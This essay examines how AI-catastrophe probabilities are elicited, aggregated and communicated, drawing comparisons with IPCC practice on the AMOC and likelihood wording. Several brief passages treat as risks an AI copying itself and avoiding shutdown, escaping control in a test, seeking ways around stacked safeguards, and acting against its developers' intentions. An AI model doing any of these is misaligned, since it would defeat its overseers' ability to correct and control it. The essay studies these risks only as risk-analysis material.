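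The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement did not come mainly from misunderstanding. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the sceptics gave this 90%, the worried group 88%). The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when AI might do great harm and which harms count, rather than whether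 it will do any.

### A Delphi panel and a panel of machines

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5% assuming no new safeguards, and about 12% assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

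These figures look high beside those of another panel. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave at most a one in four chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave almost as high a probability to a single risk out of 24, with a threshold of a million deaths or the same $100 billion. Some of the difference arises because their definition also included intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy, and because experts were to choose the highest grade that any type of harm reached, as MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* shows.

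Recruitment may explain more. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the ratings for dangerous capabilities came largely from people who study them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both features could inflate the estimates. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% measures only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, so it does not account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

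The newest panels use AI models instead of people. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four leading models search the web and forecast catastrophes every week. The institute reported that, at launch, the models' median probability of AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while the institute's human experts gave 2%. Soon afterwards, Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as under 5%. If the figure did fall within weeks, the change probably reflects the models or their searches more than any new evidence about the risk.

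The case for such forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. But good scores on questions that are soon settled are weak evidence that a person or a machine can accurately forecast unprecedented disasters decades away. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) identifies two further problems, overconfidence and reflexivity (a forecast can change what it predicts).

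Agreement among models is also weak evidence that their answer is right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to essentially the question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Newer models gave more uniform answers, but not higher ones. All 241 models learned from overlapping text, which includes published surveys and p(doom) figures. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then n models carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models carry about as much information as two independent ones. AIRO's four models all come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

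### How the combining rule decides the headline

A panel's headline probability depends on how the organisers combine the experts' answers. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. A third method averages the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of each probability p and converts the result back to a probability. In the first row below, nine experts say 1% and one says 60%. Each of the other rows changes a single answer.

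| Ten experts' answers | Median | Mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 60% | 1% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| The 60% becomes 99% | 1% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| One of the 1%s becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert. The log-odds average is strongly affected by anyone who is extremely confident in either direction, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, but it can jump when only a few experts change their minds. If four of the ten say 60% and the rest say 1%, the median is 1%, but it rises to 60% if two more switch to 60%.

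In the 2023 survey, answers to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%, so two newspapers could have reported risks that differed threefold from the same answers. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute normally reports medians, which makes Saeri's panel look more worried relative to the Institute's than it would if both used the same statistic.

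No rule is right for every purpose. The mean is appropriate for a decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The median is safer if some respondents may have misread the question or answered carelessly. Averaging log odds often works well on ordinary forecasting questions, but there is little evidence about how it performs on rare disasters. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the answers and state it beside the result. They should also publish every individual answer as a dot on a chart, so that readers can see, for example, that nine experts answered 1% and one answered 60%, which none of the three averages would show.

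### The case against combining at all

Some specialists in elicitation would go further and publish no average. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, the climate researcher David Keith (1996) pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Granger Morgan (2014) warned against averaging the judgments of experts who have different ideas about how the world works.

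The AI debate fits this warning closely. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Weighted equally, these have a mean of about 10% and a log-odds average of 1.7%, and neither figure matches what either side believes. Adding more panels does not help much. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticizes existing aggregate forecasts for differing by more than a factor of ten, and its author trusts none of them more than his own estimate, which is 50% for AI.

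A government still has to decide, but it may not need a combined probability. It can test a policy against each view separately. Suppose a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk, and we value the loss at the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion. The programme is worth about $10 trillion on the sceptics' estimate and $1,600 trillion on the worried group's. If it costs $100 billion, both sides should support it. The 2022 tournament produced agreement of this kind. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risks.

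When a decision does depend on which side is right, as it might for a ban on advanced AI, somebody has to choose how much weight to give each view. Averaging survey answers hides that choice, because the weights then depend on how many people from each side the organisers invited.

### What could test the experts on AI

Cooke's test questions work reasonably well for ice sheets because organisers can ask about related quantities, such as how much ice Greenland lost over a given period. An expert whose ranges for recent losses are far too narrow will probably be overconfident about 2100 too. Judging whether West Antarctica's ice sheet will collapse requires extrapolating much further, but a collapse would involve the same ice and some of the same processes.

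Many questions about AI could test experts' forecasting, such as how the next models will score on tests of dangerous capabilities, how much money people will lose to AI-enabled crime, or whether a government will block a release. It is harder to find questions that bear on extinction. From 2022 to 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts devise questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk the most, and it published 75 of them. The 2023 collaboration also searched for such questions, and one of the best was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

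Test questions for AI can therefore expose people who are overconfident or badly informed, but they cannot yet show who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Giving the specialists twice the superforecasters' weight would raise the mean of the two groups' median extinction estimates from 1.7% to 2.1%. Even this small adjustment relies on the unproven assumption that people who predict benchmarks better also predict extinction better. Organisers should still use such questions, and publish the results with and without performance weights.

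### Whether worried people fill the sample

Many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they already thought the risk was high. Their estimates are therefore partly a reason they are in the sample of experts, rather than a result of their research. Climate science has a milder version of this problem. Someone who finds ice-sheet collapse plausible may be more inclined to study it, but glaciologists can have full careers without believing that a collapse is near.

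Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who find AI frightening may avoid building it, and those who stay often have money and status at stake in its success. The bias therefore depends on the panel. The 2023 collaboration deliberately recruited its worried members through referrals from staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism community. Their 20% is the view of people chosen for being worried, so it would be misleading to present it as the view of AI experts. The bias is probably substantial for Saeri and colleagues' panel and smaller for the 2023 survey, which drew on everyone who had published at six venues.

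If worried experts are more likely to take part, the effect on the group's estimate depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose a fifth of a field puts the risk at 20% and everybody else puts it at 1%. The mean for the whole field is 4.8%. If the worried fifth are three times as likely to take part, they make up 43% of the sample and the mean rises to 9.1%, while the median stays at 1%. If they are five times as likely to take part, they become the majority and the median rises to 20%. Organisers can guard against this by inviting people according to a published rule and reporting results separately for safety specialists, other AI researchers and outside forecasters.

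## Deciding whether the evidence supports a number

Experts will give a probability for almost anything if asked, so having a figure doesn't indicate that the evidence supports one. IPCC authors work under written rules about when to give a probability, and these rules rely on a separate scale for grading the evidence.

### The confidence scale

Somebody who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads has very good evidence for putting the chance of heads at 50%. If they knew only that a coin was bent, they might also say 50%, because they would have no reason to favour either side. Ten more tosses would hardly change the first estimate but could change the second a lot.

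The IPCC's confidence scale, which has five grades from very low to very high, is meant to capture this difference. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to choose a grade. Author teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement both raise the grade, but no formula turns the two ratings into a grade, so two teams could grade the same combination differently.

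Authors give either a confidence grade or a probability when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. When only one of these conditions holds, they do so if they can. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that and give neither a grade nor a probability.

The note also links what authors may say to what they know. Authors should not even assign a confidence grade if the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or impossible to measure. If they know the direction or rough size of a change, they can grade their confidence in it. They can give a probability for a single event if they can determine one, possibly from an expert survey, but their confidence should then be high or very high. The note also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so the person with the bent coin should not use it.

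### How "medium confidence" lost its number

The IPCC used to define confidence levels as probabilities. In the first guidance, written in 2000 for the third assessment report, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider defined medium confidence as a 33% to 67% chance that a finding was correct. The IPCC's (2005) guidance for the fourth assessment report (AR4) changed this to about 5 in 10. An independent review in 2010 found that some AR4 authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers that year and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one aim was to distinguish the different scales more clearly.

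The IPCC kept the 2010 rules for AR6, mainly for consistency with AR5, and does not seem to have revised them for AR7. Its *Background material* (2026) still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The panel circulated this document before a February workshop but has not endorsed it.

The distinction between likelihood and confidence is still unclear, even to the IPCC authors who apply it. In interviews published in 2020, most of those who discussed the two scales treated likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as a judgement about whether to believe it, but one said that "very confident" and "very likely" meant much the same in practice. They also disagreed about whether a likelihood needs a separate confidence grade or already implies high confidence.

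Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) quotes an AR5 statement that the warming needed to trigger tipping points is uncertain but that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The statement ends with "(medium confidence)", and readers can't tell whether this grade applies to both claims or only to the second.

Both scales are worth keeping because many important findings have no defensible probability, and a probability alone doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Two outside experts made this case to Future Earth. The statistician David Spiegelhalter sympathised with the IPCC's efforts to report both. James Painter, who studies climate journalism, thought that policymakers might dismiss an outcome described only as improbable, but would take notice if scientists were also highly confident that its effects would be severe. However, the scales' names are too similar,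 and "strength of evidence" would have been much harder to mistake for a probability than "confidence".

Weakly supported findings tend to be left out of the summary that governments read. In the 2019 report on the ocean, low-certainty statements were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summary. One author explained that governments would ask why scientists were telling them about something in which they had low confidence. Leaving these findings out is a sensible way to save space on most topics, but it is dangerous for catastrophes because the worst outcomes often have the least evidence.

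### The collapse of the AMOC

The IPCC's three most recent assessments of an AMOC collapse before 2100 show what happens when authors lose faith in a number.

| Report | Collapse before 2100 |
|---|---|
| AR5 (2013) | Very unlikely |
| Special report on the ocean (2019) | Very unlikely (medium confidence) |
| AR6 (2021) | Medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse |

The 2019 report kept AR5's limit of 10% but warned that the support for it was only moderate. This stretched the 2010 rules, under which a likelihood should have high confidence behind it. AR6 gave no probability. There was reason to doubt the climate models, because many have errors that may make the simulated AMOC too stable, and many leave out meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet.

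AR6's wording follows the rules more closely but is less useful. AR6 did not conclude that the chance of a collapse was above 10%, only that the evidence no longer firmly supported that limit. Someone planning for northern Europe's food supply cannot tell from "medium confidence" whether to prepare for a 1% risk or a 30% one. A reader who remembers the AR4 definition might infer a 50% chance of collapse. The 2019 wording is the best of the three because it gives planners a number with a warning not to rely on it too heavily.

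AR6 did handle the consequences well. It said that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and rainfall. Mastrandrea and colleagues had recommended grading causes and effects separately in this way, so that doubt about whether a disaster will happen does not hide strong evidence about what it would do.

In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen supplied the missing number, estimating that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the current began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, which makes its fluctuations larger and longer-lasting. The Ditlevsens found both signs in the temperature record and extrapolated to estimate when the AMOC would tip.

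The range accounts for statistical noise, but it is valid only if the temperatures track the AMOC and the AMOC is heading steadily for a tipping point of a particular mathematical form. When Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and assumptions in 2024, the method gave dates from 2050 to 8065. The increased fluctuations may still be a real warning, but they cannot support a date.

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers that the risk of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation had been greatly underestimated. They argued that medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse was not reassuring. They were right, but they were pointing out a gap in knowledge and had no agreed probability to offer.

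Later studies conflict less than they seem to. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme warming or extreme amounts of fresh water. The AMOC weakened but did not collapse completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continue well beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in every run with very high emissions, and in some with lower emissions. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a shutdown and by what date. A weak, shallow circulation can be classed as surviving or as shut down, and a shutdown that becomes unstoppable this century may not finish until the next. Researchers have not resolved whether the models make the AMOC too stable.

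The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports that governments deferred a decision on holding an expert meeting about high-impact events and tipping points at the meeting where they approved the outlines of the AR7 reports.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The Ditlevsens' range is valid only if their method is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is true of every calculated risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

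P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is right. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the total probability, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

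A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They note that the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or somebody may have made an error in the calculation. Even when lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model a 95% chance of applying it well, and the calculation a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 7% chance of failing.

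The correction moves extreme estimates towards the middle, so it can also lower them. Taken at face value, the Ditlevsens' range implies a 97.5% chance of collapse by 2095. If their method had a 10% chance of being sound, and the risk were otherwise 5%, the overall risk would be about 14%, far below their figure but still above the IPCC's old limit.

For AI, suppose that any given argument about extinction has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that the risk of extinction is 5% if the argument is flawed. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 then rises to 1.3%, while an estimate of 10% falls only to 9%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% falls to 81%, which raises the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to almost 1 in 5. Estimates very close to 0% or 100% therefore need by far the best arguments. But the formula doesn't make 10% well supported. It also requires a probability of extinction if the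 argument fails, which is itself an estimate of p(doom).

The formula is more useful for claims about a particular system. Suppose a company calculates that its model has a 1 in a million chance of escaping control during a test. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis missed something important, and the risk of escape in that case is 1%, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. Refining the calculation to 1 in a billion would leave that total almost unchanged. A second safety argument that was equally reliable and could fail only for unrelated reasons would cut the risk from undetected flaws a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. Such arguments are hard to find because much of the evidence about AI depends on the same assumption, that future systems will behave like present ones.

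### Whether to give a probability of AI extinction at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. Estimates of asteroid risk have the first two, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. Estimates of AI extinction risk have neither, so a forecaster would have to persuade sceptics with their record alone.

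They argue that it can't, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never gives a number below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% reliability that the first is better.

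The number of questions needed falls to roughly 100,000 if both forecasters answer the same ones. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, and organisers could realistically test AI forecasters on that many. However, skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about extinction, a problem that test questions for AI already face and that Narayanan and Kapoor also raise.

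They also argue that a state can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them a justification, and that a reasonable person doesn't have to accept "a forecaster thinks the risk is 10%" as one. They therefore want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

A reader replied beneath the essay that the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would probably increase it, as they also claim. Policies should then be beneficial whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That principle is defensible for a ban on releasing open models but weak for public spending on research, which restricts hardly anyone.

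A more fundamental reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on an implicit one. The programme from the previous section costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, a loss valued at $80 quadrillion, so it is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. A government that accepts those figures and still rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if the risk were below that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to setting a threshold of their own when they call a p(doom) of 15% about a thousand times too high for the label "techno-optimist".

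This reply is correct, but it proves less than people who quote p(doom) figures tend to assume, because a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold. Arguing that the risk exceeds 1 in 80,000 is much easier than arguing that it is 10%, and the easier claim is enough for many decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when the threshold is several per cent, as it might be for a long ban on advanced AI, because the existing evidence cannot show whether the risk is above or below it.

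Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when someone in Hubinger's position says "10%", most people assume an expert has worked it out from evidence, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but wants those who warn the public to explain how things could go wrong without giving a figure. However, leaving out the figure hides whether the speaker means 1% or 50%, which matters to anyone deciding what to do. Publishing the state of the evidence beside the number would address much of his objection and keep that information.

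### A probability with a grade for its evidence

Under the 2010 rules, a panel on AI could not give a probability of extinction. It would report limited evidence and low agreement, probably without a confidence grade. Following the rules that strictly would be a mistake. AR6 gave no probability of an AMOC collapse, which left planners with a precise but poorly supported date from elsewhere, and p(doom) figures are already far more widespread than that date.

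A panel could instead follow the pattern of the 2019 ocean report and write, "In a 2022 tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. The evidence is limited and experts disagree strongly." Plain words about the evidence are safer than "low confidence", which readers could take to mean that the true risk must be lower than the figure. That would be a mistake, because low confidence in an estimate, such as the 50% chance of heads for the bent coin, doesn't make the event less likely.

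A panel should give reasons for its grade. GRADE, a medical framework, lists five weaknesses to look for in a body of evidence: bias, inconsistency, imprecision, indirectness and selective publication. The IPCC's workshop paper calls it complementary to the IPCC's own guidance. The last two weaknesses are especially relevant to AI, because tests cover only existing models and companies choose which results to publish. A panel could also grade each step separately, as AR6 did for the AMOC. Experts who disagree about whether AI will escape human control may agree much more about how bad that would be.

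The grade of the evidence makes little difference to a single decision that cannot wait, because the expected loss depends only on the probability, but it matters when waiting is possible. Suppose an expensive safeguard is worthwhile if the risk is above 3%, and the current estimate is 5%. If the evidence is strong, the government should act. If the evidence is so thin that a year's research would move the estimate to either 1% or 9%, with equal chances, waiting would avoid paying for a safeguard that isn't worthwhile half the time. Waiting makes sense only if the danger is unlikely to arrive, or become irreversible, within the year.

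### Earning a better grade

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society, record the evidence and assumptions for each path, and choose bands for likelihood and severity, typically a factor of ten wide, instead of exact figures.

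The main difficulty is that AI systems don't fail like pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues note that a neural network does not divide neatly into components with known failure rates, and that an AI system may discover ways to fail that no assessor listed. Multiplying failure probabilities can then give a badly wrong answer. If three safeguards each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. But if the system is actively looking for a way around them, whatever defeats one safeguard may defeat them all, and the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

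Broad probability ranges widen quickly when they are multiplied together. If the probability of each of three steps is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product could be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Any path that the assessors missed also makes the total too low. For extinction, the resulting range might be no narrower than the spread of existing p(doom) figures.

Even so, breaking the path to catastrophe into steps could improve the evidence in a way that another survey could not. It replaces one unanswerable question with several smaller ones, some of which testers can investigate directly, for example by trying to get a model past each safeguard, separately and in combination. The evidence grades for those steps could rise within months. But the grade for the whole path should be no higher than the grade for the essential step with the weakest evidence. For extinction, that step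 will usually be the behaviour of a system nobody has built yet.

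## Choosing words or figures for a probability

Anyone who publishes a probability must choose between a figure and a word such as "unlikely". The IPCC mostly uses words, each with a published range of probabilities. Psychologists have tested these words since 2009 and found that readers often misinterpret them, even with the definitions in front of them. The AI company Anthropic now also rates catastrophic risks in words, but without attaching figures.

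### The likelihood scale

The table shows the IPCC's likelihood scale as Mastrandrea and colleagues set it out in 2010, including three extra terms that authors may use when appropriate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Extremely likely (extra term) | at least 95% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| More likely than not (extra term) | over 50% |
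| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely (extra term) | at most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance fits all four of the bottom terms. This lets authors state a limit when that is all they know, for example by writing "very unlikely" when the evidence shows only that a probability is at most 10%. But in ordinary conversation people use the strongest description they can support. A reader who sees "unlikely" may reasonably conclude that the authors could not say "very unlikely", and that the chance is therefore between 10% and 33%, when the authors may have meant anything from 0% to 33%.

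"Unlikely" is too broad a term for a catastrophe whose probability might be 0.1% or 10%, because it covers both, although the expected loss is a hundred times greater at 10%. Even the lowest term on the scale, "exceptionally unlikely", is too broad, because it covers probabilities on both sides of 1 in 80,000, the threshold above which the $100 billion safety programme discussed earlier is worth its cost.

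Mastrandrea and colleagues preferred figures. They advised authors with enough information to give a full distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without using likelihood terms.

### How readers interpret the terms

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 volunteers sentences from AR4 and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Some volunteers had no guide, some could consult the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each term. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. The misreading persisted among volunteers who could consult the table, but printing the range in the sentence reduced it. Budescu's team found the same pattern among American adults in 2012, and in 2014 among people from 24 countries answering in 17 languages.

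Averaging accounts for part of the pull towards 50%. An answer for "very unlikely" can't be below 0% but can be far above 10%, the top of the IPCC's range. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 90%, the average is 13.5%, even though nine of the ten understood the term. But many individual answers also fell outside the IPCC's ranges, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. People already have their own meanings for everyday words, and probably see little reason to look up the IPCC's definitions.

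The severity of an event also affects how people interpret probability terms. When Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) varied how bad an outcome was without changing how often it happened, people gave the same term a higher probability for the worse outcome. One possible reason is that underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people err towards overestimating. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors that readers may adjust the terms for severity, but the IPCC uses one scale for everything from a slightly wetter winter to the collapse of an ice sheet. Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, so readers may adjust the terms a great deal, though nobody knows by how much.

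Forecasters also lose more credibility after an improbable event if they described its probability in words. When a forecaster correctly calls events with a 20% chance "unlikely", about one in five will still happen, and many people will then think the forecaster was wrong. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark compared how credible people found a forecaster after such an event when the forecast had used a word, a figure, a range of figures, or a word and figures together. Credibility fell least when the forecast had used figures alone, and a range did about as well as a single number. This result matters for AI disasters smaller than extinction, because people would survive to judge the forecaster.

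The same researchers found that adding a figure does not fully cancel the effect of a word. Many people, asked to name an "unlikely" outcome, chose one above the highest value they had been shown, and many still did so when the phrase was "unlikely (20% likelihood)". The error was less common when the figure came first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Budescu's advice to print figures beside words is therefore good for writers who must use words, but those who can choose should use figures alone, or at least put them first.

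### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but give readers different ideas about the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this, with 4,150 participants in total.

The second experiment compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" among 481 UK residents. On average, people took the first phrase to mean about 24% and the second about 19%. They then completed a sentence about a possible flood by choosing one of two reasons. When the sentence used "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with only 20% when it used "a small possibility".

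Participants also imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist used one of the phrases to describe a 3°C rise. When the phrase was "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". This makes some sense, because people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who has just suggested a higher probability.

In another task, participants saw a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea level rise, and picked an amount to complete the sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". Trouble with the graph does not explain the difference, because the roughly 86% of participants who answered all three questions about it correctly picked such amounts just as often as the rest.

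Those participants were within the IPCC's rules, since the range 0–33% includes zero. The phrase "a small possibility" excludes zero, which is an advantage in a warning.

The fifth experiment added figures. Each of 802 people read one of four statements, attributed to the IPCC, about global warming reaching 3°C.

| Statement | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on 3°C happening | Average concern |
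|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range did at least as well as the best phrase. The last statement did badly, although the IPCC often describes the probable outcome instead of the improbable one. AR6 used "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely". Such phrasing can work better without a "not". In the fourth experiment, people thought more scientists would agree that warming below 2°C was likely than that warming above 2°C was unlikely. But describing the milder outcome draws little attention to the disaster.

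In this experiment, the wording did not affect how concerned people were, although Juanchich and colleagues had expected it to. One participant remarked that "unlikely" could cause alarm by suggesting that somebody was denying the danger. But in the sixth experiment, with 873 people, participants were more concerned about climate change after "a small probability" than after "unlikely", so the evidence on concern is mixed.

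The sixth experiment also showed that the effect on perceived agreement depends on what people already believe. The effect was clear for a temperature projection based on low emissions, but not statistically significant for one based on high emissions, which was higher than participants expected. For winter rainfall in Britain, the wording had a statistically significant effect only on concern.

That limit matters for AI because extinction is far beyond what most people expect, so the choice between "unlikely" and "a small possibility" may affect perceived agreement less than it did in most of these experiments. The participants were all members of the British public reading about climate, and the results may not hold for ministers reading about AI.

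A more important difference is that experts on AI disagree about the chance of extinction by a factor of a hundred or more. Juanchich and colleagues treat higher perceived agreement as an improvement, which is fair for projections that most climate scientists accept. But a phrase that made AI experts seem to agree would mislead people, even if it drew more attention to the danger. "A small chance" is still better than "unlikely" for a warning about AI, but the writer should state in the next sentence how much experts disagree.

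### Adopting the IPCC's terms for AI

An AI safety researcher has proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in position papers and in writing for the public. Climate researchers have used defined terms for about thirty years on a very controversial subject, and one vocabulary for both fields would be easier to learn than two. The researcher would also print the range beside the term, as in "extremely unlikely (0–5%)", and accepts that figures alone are often better.

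Printing the range is a good idea, for the reasons Budescu's team found. But the terms are a poor choice for AI catastrophe, as translating some estimates from earlier sections into them shows.

| Estimate | Figure | Strongest IPCC term that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100 | 3% | Extremely unlikely |
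| AI researchers' median for extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Extremely unlikely |
| Hinton's range for extinction | 10–20% | Unlikely |
| Amodei's chance that things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Unlikely |

Under this scheme, Hinton's warning becomes "it is unlikely that AI will cause human extinction". The sentence is correct by the IPCC's definition, but most people would find it reassuring. The scale has three terms for probabilities of up to 10% but only "unlikely" for those between 10% and 33%, where several of the best-known warnings lie. Its lowest category is 0–1%, although small differences in probability within that range can determine whether a precaution is worth taking. According to the proposal, the field may need more extreme terms, and figures could be used in those cases.

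Bands a factor of ten wide, like those that Wisakanto and colleagues use for AI systems, would suit the subject better. An estimator could choose among under 0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and over 10%, or name two neighbouring bands if unsure. The bands do not overlap, and adding words to them would gain little. The IPCC rule worth copying is that a word for a probability must have a published range that everyone who uses the word must follow.

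### What "very low" means in a risk report

Anthropic's reports show why AI developers need such a rule. In October 2025, the company published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own against its developers' intentions and thereby contribute to a later catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). It rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think the pathways to catastrophe were understood well enough for a consensus on a precise figure.

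That is a good reason not to publish a single precise figure, but not to withhold a range or the separate estimates of the people who could not agree. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* makes a related point in favour of comparisons. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify, but people may still be able to judge whether one model is riskier than another. Comparisons are useful for following a trend, but they cannot show whether the risk is acceptable, since half of a rival's risk could be half of 0.01% or half of 10%. For example, Anthropic described one model's risk as "very low, but higher than" that of earlier models, so the reader learns that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

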